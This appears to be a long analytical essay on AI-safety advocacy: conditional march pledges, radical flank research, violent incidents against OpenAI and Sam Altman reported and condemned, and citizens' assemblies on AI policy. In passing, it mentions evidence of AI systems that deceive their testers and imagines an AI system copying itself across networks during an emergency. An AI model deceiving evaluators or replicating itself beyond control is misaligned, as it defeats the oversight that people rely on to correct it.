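Someone who wants a pause may reasonably decide not to march for one. A trip to Washington takes money and a weekend, and a tiny march might suggest that hardly anyone cares. If every supporter expects the others to stay home, nobody goes, even though all of them would gladly join a huge crowd. This is a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do.

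The "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" campaign, named after a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a conditional pledge. People promise to march in Washington only if 100,000 people pledge, and the campaign aims to give them at least a month's notice. Suppose the trip costs a supporter $500, and the supporter would value joining a march of 100,000 at $2,000 but a march of 1,000 at nothing. Going without knowing the turnout risks wasting $500. With the pledge, the supporter spends nothing if the campaign falls short and comes out $1,500 ahead if it succeeds. Economists call this an assurance contract, and crowdfunding sites that return the money when a project misses its target work the same way. Stop the AI Race's demand applies the same structure to companies, each of which would stop only if the rest did.

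The pledge removes the fear of marching alone, but it doesn't make anyone keep their word. Once 100,000 people have signed, a single absence makes almost no difference, and there is no penalty for staying home. Raemon acknowledged in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* that most signers will mean only that they intend to make an effort. One reader of the post said that even with 30 days' notice they could attend on fewer than half of all possible dates.

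Raemon, who designed the pledge page, wanted to raise its signatures from 711 to more than 1,000 so that visitors would start to think the march might happen. By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged and 1,896 had asked for notifications. The campaign had about 1% of the pledges it needed, and MIRI was still asking for more in August.

Some readers thought a target of 10,000 would work better, because a successful first march would bring more people to the next. One cited Moscow in 2011, where a large rally against electoral fraud led to a larger one. Raemon replied that the first Moscow rally already had at least 50,000 people, that recruiting 10,000 strangers would take about as much work as recruiting 100,000, and that many supporters would make one great effort but not several. This reasoning depends on the march eventually reaching people far outside AI safety, and the post accepts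 that this would probably take a broader message than the book's. The November march in London is some evidence for starting smaller, since PauseAI UK built up to a march of nearly 1,000 people by holding smaller protests first.

### The radical flank effect

Protest groups that use unpopular tactics, such as blocking roads or breaking windows, may still help their more moderate allies. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. In each experiment, participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group in the same movement that varied in how radical it was. They supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics,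 such as property destruction or violence, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims did not have this effect. If that holds for AI, Stop AI might make PauseAI look more moderate by holding blockades, but does little to do so by demanding a permanent ban.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, which took no part in the disruption, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The rise is small, equal to about 37 of the people surveyed. The study also had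 no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, so other news that week could account for some of the rise.

Staff of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest and is sympathetic to it, co-wrote that study. In a 2025 report on AI, according to Transformer, the group criticised AI safety advocacy as too expert-driven and cut off from the public, and argued that social movements suit a technology that changes fast and unpredictably. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, cites Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular and, by the group's own account, did not achieve their goals. But Social Change Lab credits the roadblocks with making home insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Rogers also warns that protest can have the opposite effect, particularly when people turn to violence.

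Friends of the Earth is a household name in Britain, so people could easily tell it apart from Just Stop Oil. Few people could tell PauseAI from Stop AI, and those who can't may blame each group for what the other does.

### The threat at OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat attributed to an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence.

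Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server over about two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and that violence was contrary to everything it stood for. Police soon arrested two more people, who reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, over a shooting at the house.

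OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that an account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post let opponents link the book to the attack, though it does not show that the book caused it. Many people outside the AI world cheered the attack on social media, according to Transformer, while safety advocates condemned it.

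The experiments by Simpson and colleagues might suggest that even violence makes peaceful groups look better, but it could still harm the policy those groups want. *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow's study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, found that non-violent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6% to 2.5%. Where protesters started violence, news coverage moved from civil rights to crime and disorder, and Wasow estimates that this shifted 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. Wasow was studying mass unrest, however, and a lone attacker may have much less effect on voters.

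### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a popular movement would probably do safety advocates more harm than good. He thinks useful policies change too quickly for a movement to follow. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or for rules that apply above a fixed amount of computing power, would already have been out of date. Experts can drop a demand when the technology changes, but people who joined a movement for that demand may feel betrayed. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits and judge their progress by the number of deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall in the same way.

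PauseAI partly avoids this by asking for a halt until development is safe, a demand that does not depend on any particular model or technical threshold. The difficulty returns when a legislature offers less than a halt. Protesters who marched for one might see a bill such as Schiff's MONITOR Act as a good first step or as a sell-out, and their leaders would have no agreed standard to persuade them with.

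Leicht also expects other causes to take over. Anger about jobs, the environment or big technology companies motivates far more people than fear of losing control of AI does, and politicians could satisfy it with laws that do nothing about extinction. There were signs of this in 2026. Protesters at the October walkout carried placards about water and data centres. Pull the Plug's published aims for the December march covered copyright, surveillance, misinformation and environmental damage, but not extinction. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a safety advocate who went to a joint march by PauseAI and Pull the Plug had mixed feelings about it and called some of the other concerns, such as water use, "dumb". Raemon also worries that other causes would take over a long campaign, and prefers a single large march partly for that reason.

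Felix de Simone of PauseAI US replies that the group welcomes people with any concern about AI if they agree with its solutions. This condition protects the demand at events PauseAI runs, but PauseAI can't enforce it across a coalition. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Trazzi quotes, expected about half the July marchers to come from anti-data-centre and similar groups, and thought this was "how this basically has to work". Rogers thinks policy experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects.

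Leicht's third objection is that protesters will damage the reputation of moderate experts. Leicht accepts the research on radical flanks but says moderates benefit only if people see them as clearly separate, which is unlikely when the same donors fund both. Shared funding would also make it easier to dismiss public support as astroturfing. Moderates were already sensitive to such associations. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, had parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks, when podcast clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

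Transformer suggests the opposite, that organised politics gives angry people something better to do than attack executives. Decades of alarming messages about climate change have not led to much violence against oil executives. But the suspect in the Altman case had spent two years in PauseAI's public chat, which evidently did not prevent the alleged attack. Writing messages on a server is very different, though, from belonging to a local group that meets and lobbies.

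Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow causes, such as artists defending copyright or workers defending jobs, to a general movement. Leicht's model is the youth organisation Encode, which has campaigned against AI-generated child abuse images. Many of the October walkout's partners had their own constituencies, including nurses and students, but Irreplaceable united them behind a single demand to freeze AI.

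## How a citizens' assembly could change AI policy

An assembly can change AI policy only if six steps succeed. A body with power over the subject has to commission it and ask a question that residents can answer. A fair cross-section of the public has to accept the invitation and hear balanced evidence. The members then have to agree on recommendations specific enough to act on, and someone in authority has to respond. Because every step is necessary, even a well-run assembly can fail to change policy. To use an invented figure, if each step had a 70% chance of success, independent of the others, all six would succeed only about 12% of the time.

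### The assemblies so far

Governments, universities and charities have held at least five assemblies or similar panels on AI since 2024. While Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, its foreign ministry convened 60 residents and published their conclusions in the presidency's report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The Taiwanese assembly, which the digital ministry held online in March 2024, covered false information and deepfakes as well as the fraudulent advertisements that Tang describes, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*.

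IPPOSI, a platform for patient groups, scientists and industry, then organised an Irish jury to consider AI in healthcare, as The Irish Times reported in *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). The EPFL AI Center, at a technical university in Lausanne, ran an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland and described it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Snohomish County's assembly met in spring 2026, and a reporter who attended described it in KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

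| Assembly | Members and length | Question | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2024 | 60, three weekends | How AI should develop in Europe | Nine key messages | Politicians welcomed the report at a closing event |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 447 online, one afternoon | How to use AI against false information | Opinions on set policy options | Ministry took the results to technology companies; an anti-fraud law followed |
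| Ireland, 2024 | 24, September to December | How to use AI in healthcare | 25 recommendations | The organiser had no power to carry them out |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40, four days | What role AI should play in society | 20 proposals | Nobody had a duty to reply |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 or 40, three weekends | How the county should use AI | 35 recommendations | The council recognised the work in July |

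A sixth assembly began this autumn. About 65 Brussels residents are advising the regional government on responsible digital technology, according to Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*. It is the region's fourth climate assembly, so its main concern is sustainability.

### Finding someone to commission it

Calls for a citizens' assembly on AI often don't lead to one. In Ireland, where earlier assemblies led to referendums, a parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology in December 2025, as one of 85 recommendations reported by the national broadcaster RTÉ. The committee called for it again in June. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice chair, who belongs to a governing party, was still urging the government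 to act. In Scotland, 99 people took part in a one-day "stakeholder assembly" this spring, and its report proposed a citizens' assembly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

Snohomish County got past this step because two politicians wanted help with a problem they already had. Journalists had revealed that city employees in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy, with few rules. Nate Nehring, a Republican on the county council, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, already worked together on reducing partisan hostility. They proposed the assembly, and the council approved it 3 to 1, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Nehring thought AI suited the format because people had not yet taken partisan positions on it. That advantage may not last for frontier AI, since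 Congress is already divided on it.

IPPOSI and EPFL avoided the problem by commissioning their own assemblies. This guarantees that an assembly takes place, but the organiser then has to persuade a government to read the report, as a lobbyist would. A safety group that paid for an assembly would be in the same position.

Few of the bodies that could commission an assembly on severe AI risk have the power to act on its recommendations. A county council can decide which software its staff use but not what OpenAI trains. National governments could regulate developers within their borders, and most of the leading developers are in the United States. Connected by Data has set out five templates for global deliberation, including reviews of AI summits and scientific reports. Landemore wants the UN to convene a global assembly, but the UN cannot order a company to stop a training run, so the assembly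 would depend on national governments to adopt its recommendations.

### A question that members can answer

The Belgian organisers asked three very broad questions: how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European institutions and companies should focus on over five years. They wanted a vision rather than recommendations, because they feared technical advice would soon be out of date. They also let the members choose the themes. The members wrote about schools, nuclear fusion, copyright, deepfakes and taxes on robots. They admitted they had not reached a fully developed view on the economy and suggested a separate panel.

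The panel's most precise demand was that lawmakers reclassify deepfakes as high risk under the EU's AI Act. Members were surprised that the Act treats them as low risk. The demand came too late, because negotiators had agreed the text in December 2023 and the European Parliament had approved it in March 2024, a month before the panel finished.

Snohomish County had the opposite difficulty. Its question was narrow enough for the council to act on the answers, but some assembly members wanted to talk about data centres and the environment. One of them, Jessica Rhodes, said the facilitators kept steering the group back to the subject. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix.

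In Taiwan, the ministry gave members policy options under four topics, including whether to strengthen self-regulation by large platforms. This produced clear answers in an afternoon, but it let the ministry decide what the options were.

An assembly on frontier AI would need a question between these. "What should Britain do about AI?" would probably produce another broad vision. "Under what conditions, if any, should ministers be able to order a developer to stop training a model?" gives members something to decide and lets them answer that ministers should never have the power. A commissioning body that left out "if any" could be accused of deciding the answer in advance.

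### Who accepts and what they hear

The Belgian organisers sent 16,200 letters and received 1,170 positive replies, or 7.2%. Of the 7,000 people EPFL wrote to, 734 filled in a survey and 177 (2.5%) were willing and able to attend for four days.

A low response rate does less harm if the organisers can correct for it. In the Swiss survey, 44% of respondents had a university-level education, compared with 49% of volunteers and 37.5% of the members chosen by the adjusted lottery. People on the political right made up 11.2% of respondents, 6.8% of volunteers and 8.1% of members, so the lottery only partly corrected for their reluctance to volunteer. It could not correct for interest in AI, because nobody knows how interested the 6,266 people who ignored the letter were. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put some of them off.

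Tang calls the Taiwanese group statistically the same as the wider population. However, 12 of its 44 discussion groups consisted of people who worked in digital fields, according to Participedia, a public catalogue of participation projects. They may have improved the discussion, but including them makes the overall percentages a poor estimate of what ordinary Taiwanese people would think.

The choice of witnesses caused more trouble. Snohomish members heard from law professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but from no county employees, because the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department, and several members wondered why they could not question the people they were writing rules for. Members learned that the county already used an AI tool to help emergency call handlers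 decide what to ask, and they had to judge it without hearing from any of the county's call handlers.

In Switzerland the main lecturer, Marcel Salathé, worked for the AI centre that organised the assembly. The members' proposals included lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as one example. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have wanted the funding whoever had lectured. Critics could still easily use the lecturer's affiliation to question the result, and they could do the same to an assembly on an AI pause if its main speaker came from a safety organisation.

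Learning about AI also made members less wary of it, which safety advocates might not expect. In the Belgian organisers' surveys before and after the panel, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and agreement that its development was worrying fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Swiss members also reported a more favourable view at the end. In Taiwan, support for heavy fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms the information environment fell by 4.4 percentage points, to 85.5%, according to a ministry figure quoted in a Japanese-language note, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*.

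None of these exercises shows what people would think after hearing the case for severe risk. The Belgian panel began with demonstrations of 15 current AI applications, and its organisers deliberately left out how the technology works. Salathé's lecture covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs and Swiss projects. People who spend a weekend with useful products will probably come away less anxious. They might react differently after a day of evidence on AI systems that deceive their testers, but campaigners who call for an assembly should not assume so.

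### What members said about severe risk

None of the five assemblies had loss of control or extinction as its main subject, and in Taiwan, Ireland and Snohomish County the question put to members left little room to discuss either. The Belgian members could choose their themes and came somewhat closer. They wanted global agreements on AI, citing those on nuclear weapons and landmines as precedents, and suggested that willing countries begin without waiting for the rest. They also wanted humans to keep ultimate responsibility for decisions in war.

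These ideas would help someone arguing for a treaty, but the Belgian agreements were to cover ethics, climate and social justice. The members also wanted the EU to invest much more in AI, and they worried that global rules could slow Europe down and benefit other powers. A pause would have conflicted with much of their report.

The Swiss case is more informative because the survey measured what people thought beforehand. Of the respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. In the preamble to their report, the members called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to make decisions on its own. But none of their proposals turned this concern into a rule for developers of advanced AI. They proposed an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a task force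 against cybercrime, labels for human-made work, and more money for sports clubs.

Members had this concern, but it didn't become policy. They had to reduce eight groups of issues to five, and they may have found it easier to write proposals about schools and jobs, which they knew from experience. Someone who wants an assembly to deal with loss of control would probably have to get the subject into the question members are asked and the evidence they hear, because members seem unlikely to develop a policy on it unprompted.

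In November 2023, Connected by Data took a panel of 11 members of the public to events around the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. The panel recommended a global governing body for AI, but its members attended public fringe events while governments and companies met separately.

### Recommendations a government can act on

A minister can praise a proposal to raise awareness of AI without changing any policy. Several of the Swiss proposals are this vague, perhaps because the members drafted, debated and approved the whole list on their last day. The French climate convention, by contrast, had legal experts help its members write proposals in a form close to legislation.

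The Snohomish recommendations were more practical. Members wanted county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, humans to make all final decisions, and residents to have legal recourse if the county's systems leak their data. They also proposed an oversight board of technical experts, residents and employees, partly because new problems would arise after the assembly ended.

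A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, rather than to replace whole departments or job classes, got 79% support, just short of the 80% every proposal needed to pass. Sources disagree about the size of the group. New America and the organisers' *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, published by the National Civic League, give 40 members, while KNKX gives 29. The 79% result fits KNKX's figure, since 23 votes out of 29 rounds to 79% and no number of votes out of 40 does. If 29 people voted, the proposal failed by one vote.

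An 80% threshold makes the result harder to dismiss, but it also favours proposals that few members oppose. In an assembly of 40, nine opponents could defeat a pause that 31 members supported. Snohomish County softened this effect by listing several dozen proposals that received between 50% and 80% as having "broad support". Safety advocates would have good reason to ask for the same, since a 70% vote for a pause after three weekends of study would be politically useful even if it missed the threshold.

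### What officials did with the reports

Taiwan's assembly is the one most likely to have influenced a law. The ministry that convened it had power over the subject, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs' minutes, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, record that officials then presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Less than four months after the assembly, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements and allows fines if they don't comply.

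The ministry's figures imply that about 90% of participants already supported heavy fines before deliberating, and 88.5% already thought large platforms should bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information. An ordinary poll would have shown much the same. The assembly could also show that support for regulation remained high after people had heard the arguments against it. That evidence is useful to a minister facing objections from platforms, but it doesn't show that an assembly can create support for an unpopular law.

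The Belgian members handed over their report on 25 May 2024. According to Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, the prime minister told them by video that their message had been heard, and a senior European Commission aide said the report would "be useful to the next Commission". Neither promised to adopt any of it, and the organisers had never intended the panel to feed directly into legislation. One organiser said in *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024) that it would be an "amazing success" if the findings influenced the EU's strategic agenda or if a later presidency held its own assembly. *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, from the EPFL AI Center, likewise describes EPFL's report as a "compass" for policymakers.

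Snohomish County set a higher standard, and the Herald expected its council to say which proposals it would carry out, which it would not, and why. Members presented their report on 8 July, and Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported the council's recognition of it the following week. Recognizing the report does not mean adopting its proposals, and Mead had expected some of the ideas to be "crazy and unimplementable" and others to be excellent. Still, a council that has to give reasons cannot quietly drop a recommendation. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has gone further by passing a law that requires it to debate the recommendations of its permanent citizens' council and explain any it rejects.

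AI companies have also asked the public for advice, but each company decided what to do with the results. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide a chatbot and trained a test model on them. Anthropic later added one of these principles, on disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models, but a small internal team wrote the new set it published in January 2026, with input from a few outside experts and the model itself. OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Meta has worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on several large forums, two of them on generative AI. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* said that insights from the second of these would inform research and policy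 recommendations, but this did not oblige Meta to change a product. Siu (2025), the lab's associate director, later wrote in *Let the Public Govern AI* that small groups still often decide rules for AI "behind closed doors".

### Whether legislators act on what the public thinks

A legislator who receives an assembly's report may not read it or change a vote because of it. Two American field experiments tested the effect of researchers telling legislators what their constituents think, though neither used an assembly or concerned AI.

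In 2008, New Mexico's governor called a special legislative session to decide how to spend extra state revenue. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled 10,690 residents about the governor's proposals and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion than those who didn't receive the results. Because the recipients were chosen at random, the results very probably changed some votes.

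Earlier research had shown that American politicians often misjudge their constituents' views. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online dashboard of opinion in their own districts. Despite repeated reminders, only 11% (about 260) opened it, and those who did were no better afterwards at estimating what their constituents thought.

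The results differ partly because Butler and Nickerson measured votes and Kalla and Porter measured beliefs, so both could be right. The New Mexico legislators also got a few figures about an unfamiliar proposal shortly before they had to vote on it, whereas the dashboard covered well-known national disputes, on which politicians had had years to form an impression of their voters. They also had to make the effort to open the dashboard, with no particular vote coming up.

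As in the New Mexico case, many legislators have little idea what their constituents think about frontier AI policies such as licences for training runs. But an assembly's report is more like the dashboard, because it is long, covers many subjects and arrives when the members have finished, whether or not a vote is near. Campaigners could make the report more likely to influence legislators by sending them a single recommendation from it, on one page, in the week before they vote on a matching clause.

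They would still lack what Butler and Nickerson supplied, information about opinion in each legislator's own district. An assembly of 100 people for all of Britain would leave at least 550 of the 650 parliamentary constituencies without a member. MPs could reasonably reply that 100 strangers had studied the matter but their own voters had not. One answer would be to poll each constituency on the assembly's main recommendation. The assembly would provide a specific policy that informed people supported, and the poll would show each MP whether local voters agreed. If they didn't, the MP would have a reason to ignore the assembly.

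### Tasks that suit an assembly

Residents are best placed to judge how much risk society should accept, and in return for what. Snohomish members debated this on a small scale when one group wanted the county to stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15% in an audit, and others preferred a 5% limit. An engineer can measure the error rate, but has no special authority to decide how many wrong answers residents should accept.

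An assembly could propose a limit on the risk of death that frontier AI poses to any member of the public. Britain has a precedent from nuclear power. After a public inquiry asked for guidance, the Health and Safety Executive proposed in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988) that no member of the public should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year from a large industrial hazard. Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators now judge AI companies against risk thresholds that the companies define themselves, so a public body could usefully set them instead.

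Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe the way engineers measure an error rate. Geoffrey Hinton's lower figure, a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, is about 1 in 285 a year if the risk is constant, or 35 times the nuclear limit. Other experts put the risk close to zero. A limit on risk would settle little if each side could choose an estimate that met it or broke it. Members could help more by deciding whether a developer has to show that a system is safe enough before training it, or a regulator has to show that it is dangerous before stopping it. They could make that judgement about fairness and caution without having to pick the right expert.

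An assembly is also well suited to setting limits on emergency powers, provided it does so before an emergency. Sobel's amendment would have let British ministers shut down a data centre in a catastrophe. Assembly members could consider how strong the evidence for an order would have to be, how long the order could last, whether to exempt hospitals that depend on the same computers, and when Parliament should have to confirm the order. Officials could then act quickly within limits that the public had helped to set.

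An assembly should not manage an AI emergency itself. If an AI system were copying itself across networks, officials might have only hours to act, while inviting and selecting members takes weeks. Members would also find it hard to diagnose the problem, which requires reading logs and testing models. The work may also uncover a weakness that attackers could exploit if its details became public.

Assembly members could reconvene later to judge whether a minister had stayed within the agreed limits, or whether a company had kept its published safety commitments. They would need technical findings they could understand and some access to confidential evidence. A review that relied on what the company chose to release would have the same weakness as the companies' own exercises.

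## Whether assemblies help or hinder lobbying and protest

Campaigners who call for a citizens' assembly still have to lobby or protest, first to get someone to commission it and later to get someone to act on its report. The assembly may make their other lobbying and protest more effective, but it may also take up their time, give officials an excuse to wait, or produce an answer the campaigners don't want. There are almost no examples of either effect in AI policy, so the best evidence comes from the national climate assemblies in Britain and France.

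### How the routes can support one another

Protesters can give a government a reason to convene an assembly, particularly if they have made its existing plan unworkable without agreeing on a replacement. Only a legislator or official with the authority and a budget can commission one, and insiders are more likely than protesters to know who that is. Protest isn't always necessary, since two councillors in Snohomish County got an assembly without any marches.

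An assembly's finished report gives lobbyists a new argument because it contains a specific request that they didn't write. ControlAI can already tell an MP that many scientists fear superintelligence and that polls find voters worried. After an assembly, it might add that 75 of 100 residents still wanted ministers to be able to stop a dangerous training run after hearing the objections.

Members go home when an assembly ends, and officials can then quietly drop its recommendations. A campaign group with permanent staff can keep track of broken promises, get MPs to ask questions in Parliament and organise further protests.

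### How they can get in each other's way

A minister under pressure to pass a law can announce an assembly instead and spend the next year telling critics to wait for the report. Meanwhile, the law's supporters may think they have won and stop turning up to protests, and the protest group may not regain its momentum.

An assembly given an open question may also reject a campaign's fixed demand. If PauseAI called for an assembly, it would have to accept the answer or explain why it would accept only one. If the assembly rejected a pause, PauseAI could be worse off than before, because AI companies could say that informed citizens had considered the idea and decided against it. Berglund and Schmidt (2020), in *Reimagining Democracy*, criticise the climate group Extinction Rebellion for the opposite fault, arguing that its call for an assembly became a way to avoid saying what should be done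 about the climate.

Extinction Rebellion demanded both net zero emissions by 2025 and a citizens' assembly to decide how to get there. PauseAI could similarly demand a halt and propose that an assembly set the conditions for ending it. This would protect the main demand, but the assembly would be useful only to a government that had already agreed to the halt.

An assembly campaign could also take staff time away from lobbying. ControlAI's British campaign won roughly 31 supporters' signatures a year for each person working on Parliament, so moving one of those people to an assembly campaign for a year might mean about 30 fewer. A movement's members may also have little enthusiasm for assemblies. Extinction Rebellion NYC's *Citizens' Assemblies* calls the assembly the movement's most revolutionary demand and also the one "least appreciated by most rebels".

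### Whether activists should take part

Some activists refuse to join official discussions on principle. The political theorist Iris Marion Young took their side seriously in *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001), which compares two invented characters. The deliberative democrat wants opponents to exchange reasons until they find a policy that all of them can accept. The activist prefers marches, boycotts and sit-ins, because he expects powerful people to control any discussion they agree to join.

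The democrat can answer some of his complaints. When he objects that officials deliberate behind closed doors, she agrees and wants the meetings to be public. When he says that open meetings still favour people with money and free time, she wants organisers to make a special effort to include everyone else. She has more trouble answering his complaint about what the participants are allowed to decide.

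Young's example is an anti-poverty group in the years after Congress cut welfare entitlements in 1996. The county welfare department invites the group to join an advisory board that will meet in public and include people on benefits. The group declines. The board could choose where to put a welfare office and improve how childcare support is run, but it could not open more offices or decide who gets the support. Members would spend their energy on details and lend credibility to a law they consider unjust, so they put pressure on the state legislature instead. Young thinks deliberative democrats have no satisfactory reply.

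If Snohomish County had asked a safety group to help with an assembly that could not address frontier AI, the group would have faced a similar choice, and it might reasonably have spent its time on other work.

The activist's last complaint is that people can discuss a subject freely and still share assumptions that nobody notices. Young writes that delegates to climate negotiations argue about who should cut emissions but take private cars and air-conditioned buildings for granted. An AI assembly could have the same problem if every witness assumed that companies will keep building more capable systems.

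Young concludes that people who want justice need both argument and protest, but that the two "cannot usually occur together" (quoted in Drake 2007, *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*).

Archon Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, sees less conflict between them. Fung draws on the ethics of civil disobedience to work out when someone who believes in deliberation may use pressure. Such a person should tolerate some bad decisions, assume at first that opponents will argue in good faith, and try persuasion before anything else. If persuasion fails, the pressure should be proportional to how firmly the other side refuses to deliberate. Fung allows any tactic acceptable in ordinary politics against opponents who will never deliberate.

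Fung applies this to a dispute at Harvard. Students and workers wanted the university to pay all its workers at least $10.25 an hour. Harvard's president appointed a committee of administrators and professors, which reported in 2000 that the university already paid fairly. In 2001 the campaigners occupied the administration's offices for 21 days. Harvard then set up a second committee that included four students and three union members. This committee found that pay for the lowest-paid workers fell short of the university's goals and recommended raising the minimum.

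The sit-in got the campaigners a fairer panel, which gave them much of what they wanted. This is one case at one university, but it suggests that campaigners can sometimes do better by fighting over a panel's membership and remit than by staying away. However, Fung's rules cover when pressure is legitimate, not when it will work. They are also meant for people who value deliberation for its own sake. Fung admits that the Harvard campaigners mainly wanted higher wages, and most advocates of a pause likewise care mainly about the outcome.

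The philosopher Joshua Cohen defends deliberative democracy as an ideal but calls it "not a universal political strategy" (quoted in Henry Farrell, *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power*, 2009). He allows that the parties may need a rough balance of power before they will listen to reason. AI companies and safety groups are far from that balance in Britain, where ministers meet the industry far more often.

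### How interest groups treat citizen panels

Companies can also refuse to take part. In *Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups* (2002), Carolyn Hendriks describes this happening with a citizens' jury in New South Wales in February 2001, for which she managed the research. The jury's 11 members considered whether the state should require a refundable deposit on drink containers. Environmental groups and local councils supported the deposit, and the drinks and packaging industries strongly opposed it.

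The industry groups came to planning meetings, questioned the organisers' competence and lobbied the state's premier and environment minister. A week before the jury met, they pulled out. The organisers did not want jurors to hear only one side, so they stopped the environmental groups from speaking too. Officials and academics presented the arguments instead, and the jurors were frustrated that they couldn't question the groups. The industry had expected hostility, but several jurors ran businesses, and the jury took commercial concerns into account. New South Wales did not start a deposit scheme until December 2017.

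Hendriks explains the walkout partly by what the companies stood to lose. They were used to negotiating with officials, and the jury reduced them to witnesses whom members of the public would question. *When the forum meets interest politics* (Hendriks, 2006) compared four cases and found that groups' responses ranged from cooperation to disruption. Groups were most likely to support a panel when they had something to gain from taking the argument to the public.

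On that reasoning, safety groups should welcome an assembly on frontier AI and the biggest developers should be wary of it. If Google or OpenAI withdrew, organisers who followed the New South Wales precedent would also have to exclude ControlAI and PauseAI, which would give the companies a veto over their opponents' evidence. Organisers could prevent this by announcing in advance that, if one side withdraws, an independent expert will present its case and the other side will still speak.

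### Britain: an assembly the government could ignore

In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion's supporters blocked roads and bridges in central London for more than a week, and police arrested over 1,000 of them. The group wanted the government to declare an emergency, to reach net zero emissions by 2025, and to "create and be led by the decisions of a citizens' assembly". On 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. On 20 June six of its select committees, in which backbench MPs scrutinise government departments, announced an assembly on how to reach net zero by 2050.

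Extinction Rebellion's *Response to Select Committees announcing a Citizens’ Assembly* (2019) gave credit to "peaceful non-violent protest" but denied that politicians had met the group's demand. The assembly would have no legislative power, and its members could not change the 2050 target date, 25 years later than the group wanted. The group feared that the government would use the public's voice to legitimise an unambitious target.

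The timing suggests that the protests helped, probably by making climate the obvious next subject for an assembly. But the government was about to put the 2050 target into law anyway, and MPs and their staff already knew how to commission an assembly because Commons committees had held one on social care in 2018.

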